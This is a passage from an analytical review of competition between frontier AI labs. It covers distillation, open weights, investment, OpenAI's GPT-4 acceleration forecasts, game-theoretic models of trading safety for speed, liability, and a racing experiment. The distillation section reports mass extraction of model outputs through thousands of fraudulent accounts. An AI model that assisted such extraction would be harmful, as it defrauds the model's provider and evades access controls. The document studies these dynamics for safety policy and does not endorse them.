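| Follower after the leader's success | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column shows why first launches differ from later ones. If both firms had known all along that the prize was 2, they would have started at 0.71, and the follower would have cut its effort by 29% on falling behind, just as it does with a prize of 1. News about the prize speeds up a follower only if the follower didn't already know it. The first launch of a new kind of product can therefore make every lab work harder, but later launches mostly show who is ahead. This makes the reactions to ChatGPT a poor guide to how labs respond to a routine new model, though a later launch could still surprise everyone if it opened up a new market.

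All this assumes that rivals had underestimated the prize. If they had overestimated it, a disappointing launch would discourage them more, because they would learn both that they were behind and that the prize was smaller than they thought. If the leader had kept its success secret, the follower would have carried on at 0.35, at least for a while, because it wouldn't have known that it was behind or that the prize was bigger.

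### Proof that something is possible

Researchers spend much of their time and computing power on ideas that fail. Once they know that a rival has solved a problem, they can put more effort into it without worrying that it has no solution. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls this a "four minute mile" effect in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A believable announcement and a rough description of the design were enough for a small academic team to build a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team did not know the specific architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as the team's paper. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and probably used about half the computing power.

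The other example is o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. Several labs produced their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic built one about two weeks after the announcement. Even if that is true, Anthropic was probably more than two weeks behind, because OpenAI had likely finished o1 some time before announcing it.

This channel needs only an announcement, as long as rivals believe it. A release strengthens it because rivals can test the model themselves. Even if a lab says nothing, some information still reaches rivals because researchers gossip and change jobs.

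A lab that knows something works still has a lot to do. Epoch AI notes that a follower that understood a new method on the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers with far less computing power than the leaders, use much more of that power on experiments than on their final training runs. They would be unlikely to do this if they could copy working methods from their rivals.

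### Copying through distillation

A rival that can use a model can also train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The rival sends the model thousands or millions of questions and tasks, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own model to predict them. The original technique also trained the new model to match the probabilities the stronger model assigned to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal those probabilities, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

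A rival needs access to a model to distill it, so an announcement is not enough. Releasing the model only to a few approved customers should make distillation harder, but a rival can use somebody else's account. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

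Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is unusually direct evidence of a rival reacting to a release, because Anthropic could see the requests change.

The reported total has since grown to at least 44.8 million exchanges, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) by SCSP, an American think tank. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million of these to operators linked to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the labs it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China.

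A count of exchanges doesn't show how much a rival learned from them. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured what a small open model from Meta gained from training on stronger models' answers. On school maths problems, the small model scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone. After training on the written working of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it scored between 52% and 55%. A starting score below 1% suggests that the model was partly failing to answer in the expected form, so some of this gain may come from learning the format rather than from getting better at maths. On a harder maths test, training on questions and final answers alone raised its score from 1% to 11%, and training on the stronger models' working raised it only to between 12% and 16%.

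In the same experiments, the small model learned less from summaries of a model's reasoning than from the full reasoning, but the summaries still helped. A lab that hides its model's raw reasoning can therefore slow copying without stopping it.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. That would be a large saving, but probably smaller than the spending gap between some labs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Smaller copies also lose more of the original's ability. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 80% on a maths competition, while a version that DeepSeek distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

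Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the small gap between American and Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and established that the practice is common. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model.

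Technical writers mostly agree with the sceptics. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on a frontier model's outputs gives a useful start on reasoning but is not the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects calls DeepSeek's share of the exchanges negligible, but estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of words), which could meaningfully improve the later stages of training.

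In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important. The main technical argument for this is that labs now get more of their models' performance from reinforcement learning, where another model's answers cannot replace a model's own attempts. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a lab enters a new area and needs examples to start from. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

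The timing of the catch-up doesn't show how much distillation contributed. SCSP reports that the American lead on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came more than a year before Anthropic first published its accusations, but Chinese labs may already have been copying American models. SCSP warns that benchmark data cannot separate the effect of distillation from Chinese labs' own progress.

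Distillation probably helps followers catch up faster in particular skills, such as a new kind of coding task, but it probably explains only part of why they have stayed close. Its effects also take time. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though it could help train their successors. A study of only the weeks after a launch would miss these effects.

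It is also unclear how much followers would lose without distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how the gap would change if American labs slowed down, and single out distillation as plausibly important and fixable. Interconnected, in *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects that restricting the strongest models would set some labs back only temporarily. Independent labs would suffer most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

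### Publishing the weights

A lab that publishes its model's weights hands over much more. Anyone with enough computers can run the model, change it and study how it works, and the lab cannot cut them off later. Published weights also spread capability in more than one direction. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

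But if everyone can have an advance, a lab gains less by making it first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers the extreme case of this idea. In its economic model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research can add to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's business.

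Now suppose every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. One lab's research then brings every lab's finishing date forward by the same amount, so no lab can get ahead. With *N* labs, each has a 1/*N* chance of the prize whatever it does. Because all the labs share the same frontier, each weighs the whole added risk against the benefit of finishing sooner, and they slow down to the pace they would have chosen together.

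In Gan's illustrative example with three labs, each lab spends 50% of its computing power on capability research when they race. Under full sharing, the average falls to 0.06%. The 0.06% figure depends on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Labs that saw little danger in AI would have much less reason to slow down, even if they gained nothing from being first.

Actual open-weight releases are very different from this ideal. The weights don't include the training data or the failed experiments, and a lab can publish them while it trains something better in secret. Gan notes that a delay before publication gives the publishing lab a head start, that private research restores the reason to race, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. When only some labs publish, the others can use that work without publishing their own.

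A more ordinary version of the same effect occurs through prices. Suppose a customer values a closed model at $10 a day and the best free one at $6. The closed lab can then charge up to $4. Upgrading its model to one the customer values at $12 would let it charge $6, a gain of $2. But if the free model improves to $11, the lab can charge nothing for its old model and only $1 for the upgraded one. The upgrade now adds $1 instead of $2, but without it the lab earns nothing from this customer. A lab with other businesses might give up, while one that depends on selling its best model might hurry to upgrade.

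An open release can let followers reach a capability sooner and still weaken the incentive to fund the next advance. The first effect is close to certain, since followers can use the model at once. The second depends on how completely and quickly labs share, and they currently share too little for the weaker incentive to stop the race.

### Money and researchers

A successful product also changes what investors will fund. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 put private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, at $33.9 billion in 2024. That was 19% more than in 2023 and over eight times as much as in 2022. Nearly all of the 2022 investment came before ChatGPT, which was released at the end of that November.

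ChatGPT was probably a major cause of this jump. Overall private investment in AI fell in 2023, according to the previous year's index, so a general boom cannot explain it. But image generators had already excited investors in 2022, GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and a few very large deals can make up most of the total. This kind of data also excludes publicly traded companies and firms' internal spending, according to Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2025), so it misses most of the response from Google and Meta, two of the best-funded rivals.

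The sums are now much larger. The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs* puts 2025 private investment in all kinds of AI at $344.7 billion and total corporate investment at $581.7 billion. Both categories are broader than generative AI, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2022 figure. With this much money already committed, one more strong model is unlikely to change the total much, but it could move money from one lab to another.

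An announcement can be enough to attract investors, who sometimes fund labs that have released nothing. They find steady revenue more convincing, but a lab needs a product to earn it. If a launch leads investors to back the whole field, followers that were short of money can afford to work harder, but they will have even less to spend if investors back only the winner.

Labs can buy chips faster than they can hire experienced researchers, who are few and take years to train. At first, extra funding mostly raises salaries and moves people between labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Researchers who move take what they know with them, so a launch that leads to more funding can spread knowledge that the released model doesn't reveal.

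### OpenAI's attempt to predict the effect

OpenAI tried to forecast these effects before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report it published with the model, uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and speeds up AI progress. The company recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, publicity and commercial form, would affect concrete indicators of this risk.

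The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3. According to a separate analysis in the GPT-4 system card, the model's international impact would most likely come from higher demand for competing products in other countries.

It is hard to tell what OpenAI did with this advice. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it about seven months later. In the system card, OpenAI named acceleration risk as one reason for its six months of safety work and iteration, but did not say whether the forecasts lengthened that period or why it decided against waiting longer. OpenAI also wrote that recent launches had shown the limits of keeping publicity quiet, "in particular when novel accessible capabilities are concerned". This probably refers to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had introduced as a modest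 research preview. Even if a company limits its own publicity, rivals can see how much demand there is when millions of people use the product.

Even the length of the safety work is uncertain. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the same passage and also gives six months, but readers who quoted it soon after the launch gave eight months. According to the card, some safety work began earlier, so the length depends partly on which work is counted.

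OpenAI described its forecasting method as experimental. The card gives neither the forecasters' probabilities nor the indicators they used, so outsiders cannot check the predictions against what happened or tell whether six more months would have slowed rivals a lot or hardly at all.

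## Why close races cut safety effort in theory

OpenAI's definition of acceleration risk included a fall in safety standards. The patent-race models can't explain such a fall, because firms in them choose only how hard to work. Explaining it requires a model in which a firm can also get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

Researchers have built several such models since 2013. In most of them, a small lead is more dangerous than a large one. Their results differ on whether it helps for rivals to know their positions in the race, and nearly all are built on the assumption that safety work slows development.

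### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

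Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team dislikes a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Capability and safety count equally in the score, so the follower could cancel a lead of 0.2 by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower has to cut its own to just below *s* − Δ to win.

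Follower's payoff from undercutting the leader: *s* − Δ

Follower's payoff from letting the leader win: *s*(1 − *e*)

Undercutting is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets *s* = Δ/*e*.

Leader's safety = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1

If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.75. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.15, which would be worth 0.15 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.75 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.15, so the follower has no reason to try. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the follower could beat a leader still at 0.75 with a safety of 0.55, and winning would be worth 0.55 to it instead of 0.15. The leader now has to cut its safety to 0.25 to stay ahead, which raises the chance of a disaster from 25% to 75%.

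The follower never wins in this example, but the threat of losing to it makes the leader less careful. A launch that brings a follower closer can therefore reduce the leader's safety effort, while one that extends the lead has the opposite effect because it gives the leader room for precautions. The neck-and-neck effect on effort follows the same pattern.

Enmity matters as much as the lead. With an enmity of 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for full safety.

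### More teams and more information

Armstrong and co-authors also calculated the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that differences in capability are large compared with anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

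| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is known, this is because extra teams tend to narrow the gap between the best two. That gap averages *μ*/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so with a *μ* of 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

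As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With a *μ* of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of a disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

In this model, knowing nothing about the teams' abilities is never more dangerous than knowing something, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But a lab can hardly avoid learning something about its own ability, and a release tells rivals how capable the leader is, so it is more realistic to compare the lower two rows. The added information raises the danger from 33% to 42% in one case and lowers it from 78% to 67% in another. Teams become more careful if they learn that they are far apart and less careful if they learn that they are close.

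### When luck can decide the race

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They had states in mind, but the mathematics applies equally well to companies. If *d* is a competitor's lead in performance after subtracting its safety effort, then:

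Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, a competitor wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. Cutting precautions does little to improve a competitor's chances when luck mostly decides the race, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities, unless a small lead decides the winner. A small lead doesn't seem to decide the ordinary market for AI models, since a lab that comes second still finds customers. If so, the information in a release may reduce the danger on balance. The same information would be more dangerous among labs that expect a small lead in automated AI research to settle everything.

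Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on the danger grows relative to the winner's. Each side bears the full burden of its own precautions, but both sides benefit from them, so both take too few. Counting the loser's precautions fits AI better, since a lab in third place also releases models that could cause harm.

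Close races are not the most dangerous in every model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* considers states that could deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this line of work, a larger gap is riskier when hostility is high. A trailing state that can't bear to lose may take the risk because it has little chance of winning if it is careful. This seems to describe hostile governments better than companies that can lose a race and still make money.

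### An expected release and an actual one

The models discussed so far do not include timing. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two equally capable firms that each choose when to release an AI system. The system improves as the firm works on it, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first firm to release gets a share *α* of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets the rest.

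In Qi's example, quality grows at a rate of 1 towards a maximum of 1, and the discount rate is 0.1. The value of the whole market to a firm that releases at time *t* is:

Value = exp(−0.1*t*) × (1 − exp(−*t*))

A firm with no rival would release at *t* = 2.40, when this value peaks at 0.715. A firm with a rival can either release first or let the rival go first and then release at its own best date, which is still 2.40. The two options are equally good when:

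*α* × exp(−0.1*t*) × (1 − exp(−*t*)) = (1 − *α*) × 0.715

Each firm would rather let the other go first until that moment, but from then on each would rather be first and risks being beaten if it waits any longer.

| First firm's market share | Date of first release | Quality at release | Harm (1 = undeveloped model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
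| 80% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Even a modest advantage from going first removes 70% of development time. A third firm makes it worse. If the two later firms split the remaining 40%, the first release moves from 0.72 to 0.28 under Qi's formula.

A firm hurries here only because it expects its rival to release. Once the rival has released, the firm can no longer be first. It gets 40% of the market no matter when it releases, so it goes back to 2.40 and finishes its model properly.

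The paper's results are consistent only if one firm releases at 0.72 and the other at 2.40, so its statement that both release together at the early date can't be right. If the first firm to release gets a 60% share, releasing together at 0.72 gives each firm half the market, worth 0.238. A firm that waits until 2.40 instead gets 0.286. Qi also proves that firms can't settle on the same early date, since each would gain by releasing slightly earlier, and the formula above only works if the loser waits.

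Qi uses the joint release to predict that launches will cluster, and cites four frontier models released within days of each other in November 2025 as striking confirmation. Read consistently, however, Qi's model predicts launches that are well apart, so clustered launches would count against it, or at least need another explanation.

The conclusion that a beaten firm can relax also depends on the late firm's share staying the same however late it is. If the firm instead loses customers at a continuous rate of 0.4 while it has nothing to offer, its best release date moves from 2.40 to 1.10. The first release also comes earlier, at 0.37 instead of 0.72, because coming second is now worse. An actual release can therefore hurry a rival whose customers are leaving, which is one possible explanation for OpenAI's code red.

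A real follower that has lost one race is also already in the next. It may expect the leader's next model in a few months and hurry to release its own first. The difference between expected and actual releases is clearest within one generation of models, where the prediction is that the lab most tempted to cut its testing is the one that still hopes to launch first.

Qi also claims that a compulsory wait between finishing a model and releasing it would backfire because firms would declare their models finished earlier, but the equations don't support this. A wait reduces the value of going first and the value of going second by the same factor, so a firm would declare its model finished on the same date and the same model would reach the public later.

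A bigger problem with using this model for AI safety is that it assumes better AI systems are always safer. That assumption is reasonable for errors and unreliable answers, but not for dangers that grow with capability, such as skill at hacking. For those dangers, an early and less capable release could even do less harm.

### Waiting to learn from a rival

An actual release may also slow rivals down by letting them watch what happens before they deploy. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each decide whether to deploy an AI system now or later, without knowing whether it is safe. A firm that waits can run private but imperfect tests, while deployment reveals whether the system is safe. The two systems may share flaws because they rest on similar technology, so each firm can also learn about its own system from the other's deployment.

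This gives firms one reason to deploy early and another to wait. The first to deploy gets a larger share of the market, but a firm that waits can learn from its rival's experience. When the chance that the technology is unsafe is low, the firms deploy earlier than would maximize their combined earnings. As that chance rises, they start to deploy less than would maximize those earnings, and eventually neither deploys in the first period.

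Choi and colleagues find that firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar, even though similarity also lets each firm learn more from its rival's experience. If one firm's system turns out to be safe, the other's probably is too, so a firm that waited is more likely to face a successful rival that already has most of the customers.

A race can also have more than one stable outcome, because each firm may be willing to wait if it expects the other to wait, but rush if it expects the other to rush. Both can then end up rushing only because each expects the other to. A rumour that a rival is about to launch could set this off, and a believable sign that the rival will wait could prevent it.

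Learning by watching rivals works only for problems that appear soon after release and that a firm can undo. In this model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. Labs can learn from a rival's embarrassing chatbot, but they could learn much less from a catastrophe or from published weights that nobody can recall.

### Why a shared danger may not slow anyone down

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger doesn't make everyone careful if everyone suffers the catastrophe equally. Suppose that winning is worth 10, coming second is worth nothing, and whoever deploys first has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which both sides lose *D*.

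Deploying first: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2*D*

Letting the rival deploy first: 0 − 0.2*D*

Deploying first is worth 8 more than letting the rival go first, whatever the value of *D*. With a *D* of 100, deploying first is worth −12 and letting the rival go first is worth −20, so both sides race even though both expect a loss.

The cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and is exactly as dangerous as the firm making the decision. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that cuts safety makes a disaster more likely, so the danger does restrain it. Tan's argument is strongest for a lab that believes it can't affect how careful the winner will be. A lab that thinks it is safer than its rivals would have even more reason to race.

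*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

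Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but they reduce the danger only when the number of firms is below the same critical number. Firms can then use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed, whereas with more firms the extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Limiting every lab's computing power could therefore be counterproductive in an industry with few firms. New investment after a successful launch could also do more damage if it creates new competitors than if it goes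 to existing ones.

This matches the effect of extra teams in most of Armstrong and colleagues' cases. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep the industry's total resources fixed when they add firms, while a new AI lab usually brings new money.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

Gan's model separates a lab's wish to win from its failure to account for other people's losses. Each lab always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, so competition does harm by leaving less time for safety work rather than by cutting its share. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a faster lab reaches each level of capability knowing less about how to make it safe.

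In Gan's example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that sets the best research share for the three labs together, they take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

The difference comes from how much each month of delay has to achieve. Gan measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. The minimum reduction that makes one more month worthwhile is:

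Under a common rule: *r*

For a racing lab: *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *N* is the number of labs (3), *κ* is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize (7.5%), and *π* is the prize's share of what is at stake for the industry (0.5). The racing lab's figure is 8.25%, made up of:

- 0.25% for ordinary impatience
- 0.50% because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds
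- 7.5% for the contest

A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety benefit from a month's delay as the common rule does.

Two causes add to the danger, the contest itself and labs ignoring most of the danger they add, and the contest's share depends on which one ends first. Ending the contest first cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible improvement. Making each lab count all of the danger it adds, while keeping the contest, cuts the chance to 33%, and ending the contest then provides the remaining 39% of the improvement. Because the two causes multiply each other, neither percentage is the true one, so Gan reports the average, 65%. If the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

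Gan says the calibration is illustrative. It does not measure how much competition speeds up real labs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. Gan then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so, so the contest is large in the formula because it was set to fit the assumed speed. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on the same inputs.

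The model is more useful for showing how labs might respond to safety measures. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for their customers. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also controlled their speed. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive, labs cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit by going faster.

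Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can lower the danger but can't slow the race.

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it can't react to a rival's launch. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows such reactions, including a pattern in which the leader pauses and the follower always races.

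### Does safety really cost speed?

Most of this work assumes that a lab can go faster by being less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that developing AGI without regard for safety is "faster and easier". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also makes this trade-off a central assumption of its argument.

In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, a reader of *Racing to the Precipice* objected to the paper's premise, arguing that teams would need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. This is clearly true of some precautions. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files is less safe and harder to sell. Companies that buy AI for medical or financial work also have good reason to ask for evidence that it is reliable.

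Suppose we change Armstrong and colleagues' model so that each unit of safety reduces speed by only *k* units, because customers reward safety enough to make up the rest. The follower now gains less by skimping on safety, and the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*ke*). With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 if *k* is 1. It rises to 0.5 if *k* is 0.5, and to full safety if *k* is 0.25. A close race can therefore be safe even if safety still reduces speed somewhat. In this example, it is enough for customers to make up three quarters of the lost speed.

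Liability can do some of the same work. Suppose that a team that causes a disaster also has to pay damages, *L*, measured as a fraction of the prize. The same comparison between undercutting and letting the leader win then gives:

Leader's safety = (Δ(1 + *L*) + *L*) / (*e* + *L*), up to a maximum of 1

With the same lead and enmity, and *k* back at 1, damages worth half the prize raise the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.62.

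In Qi's timing model, when the first firm gets 70% of the market, a charge equal to the harm delays the first release from time 0.38 to 0.78. That is well before the socially best date of 2.64, because each firm still wants to be first. Tan finds that large enough private liability restores caution, and so does sharing the prize with the loser.

A lab doesn't receive all the benefits of its product, so full liability isn't always the right amount. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm deploys at the right time if its share of the harm matches its share of the benefits. If consumers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. In practice, liability is weakest for the worst outcomes. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and courts may struggle to trace a harm to one lab's model.

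A lab may also delay a release for reasons other than the law. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the lab does best by giving cyber defenders a new model before everyone else. Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos Preview in this way to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. But the paper assumes that the lab values the defenders' welfare, and it includes no rival lab that could launch in the meantime. It shows that a careful release can be worth the delay to a lab that cares about the result, but not whether the lab could still delay if it faced competition.

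Capability work can also help safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the argument that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their research. If so, a lab that slowed down might learn less about safety each month. This weakens the case for delay itself, but it doesn't justify skipping tests on a model that already exists.

The premise is therefore too simple for safety as a whole but fairly convincing for some kinds of safety. Customers notice unreliable answers within days, so competition should push labs to fix them. Customers can't easily see whether a lab spent two weeks or two months testing a model for dangerous hacking skills or signs that it would deceive its makers, and most would never experience the difference. Those tests delay a launch without noticeably improving the product, so *k* is probably close to 1 for them. A lab in a close race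 could spend more on making its model dependable and still cut the tests for rare and severe dangers, and the cut would not show up in its total spending on "safety".

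## What experiments and other industries show about racing

Theories of racing are much easier to test outside AI than inside it. In a laboratory game, an experimenter can see exactly how far behind a player is and what the player does next. Biology databases and patent records cover far more races than there have been AI launches. None of these settings closely resembles a frontier lab, so their results apply to AI only where the comparison holds.

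### Safe and unsafe moves in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the most direct test of whether racing makes people careless, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them, and asked each person to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

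Unsafe development also earned a player 1.4 more points per round, whatever the other player did. But at the end, the winner (or both players, after a tie) could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

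The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting the data, and the predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60%. Participants' taste for risk, which the experimenters measured with a choice of gambles before the race, didn't predict their choices either. The experimenters later added a group facing a maximum risk of 10%, which did choose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

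Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns and found the result in the paper's title. Exploratory findings like this are weaker evidence than successful predictions, because a researcher who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. After a player chose Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. In a second analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

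The effect of position is more fragile. It depended on what both players had done in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients in the fullest analysis gives the following changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead:

| Previous round | Change in odds per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, opponent Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent Safe | +19% |
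| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

So players who were ahead were more cautious mainly when both players had just been careful. That result is just significant (*p* = 0.048), and is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. A simpler analysis that averages over all four situations shows no clear effect of position.

Unsafe moves put players ahead, so people who like taking risks tend to be in front. This can hide any caution that being in front produces.

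A bigger problem is that the rules give players who are behind a reason to take risks, because only winners and tied players can suffer a setback. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Each Unsafe round then adds 10 percentage points to a winner's chance of losing everything. Any player gains 1.4 points from an Unsafe round, but a player who is sure to win also loses about 11 on average, while a player who is sure to lose risks nothing. Someone who only wanted to earn as much as possible would therefore choose Unsafe when far behind, even with no fear of falling behind. AI labs don't have this protection, since a lab in third place can still lose customers or face lawsuits if its model causes harm.

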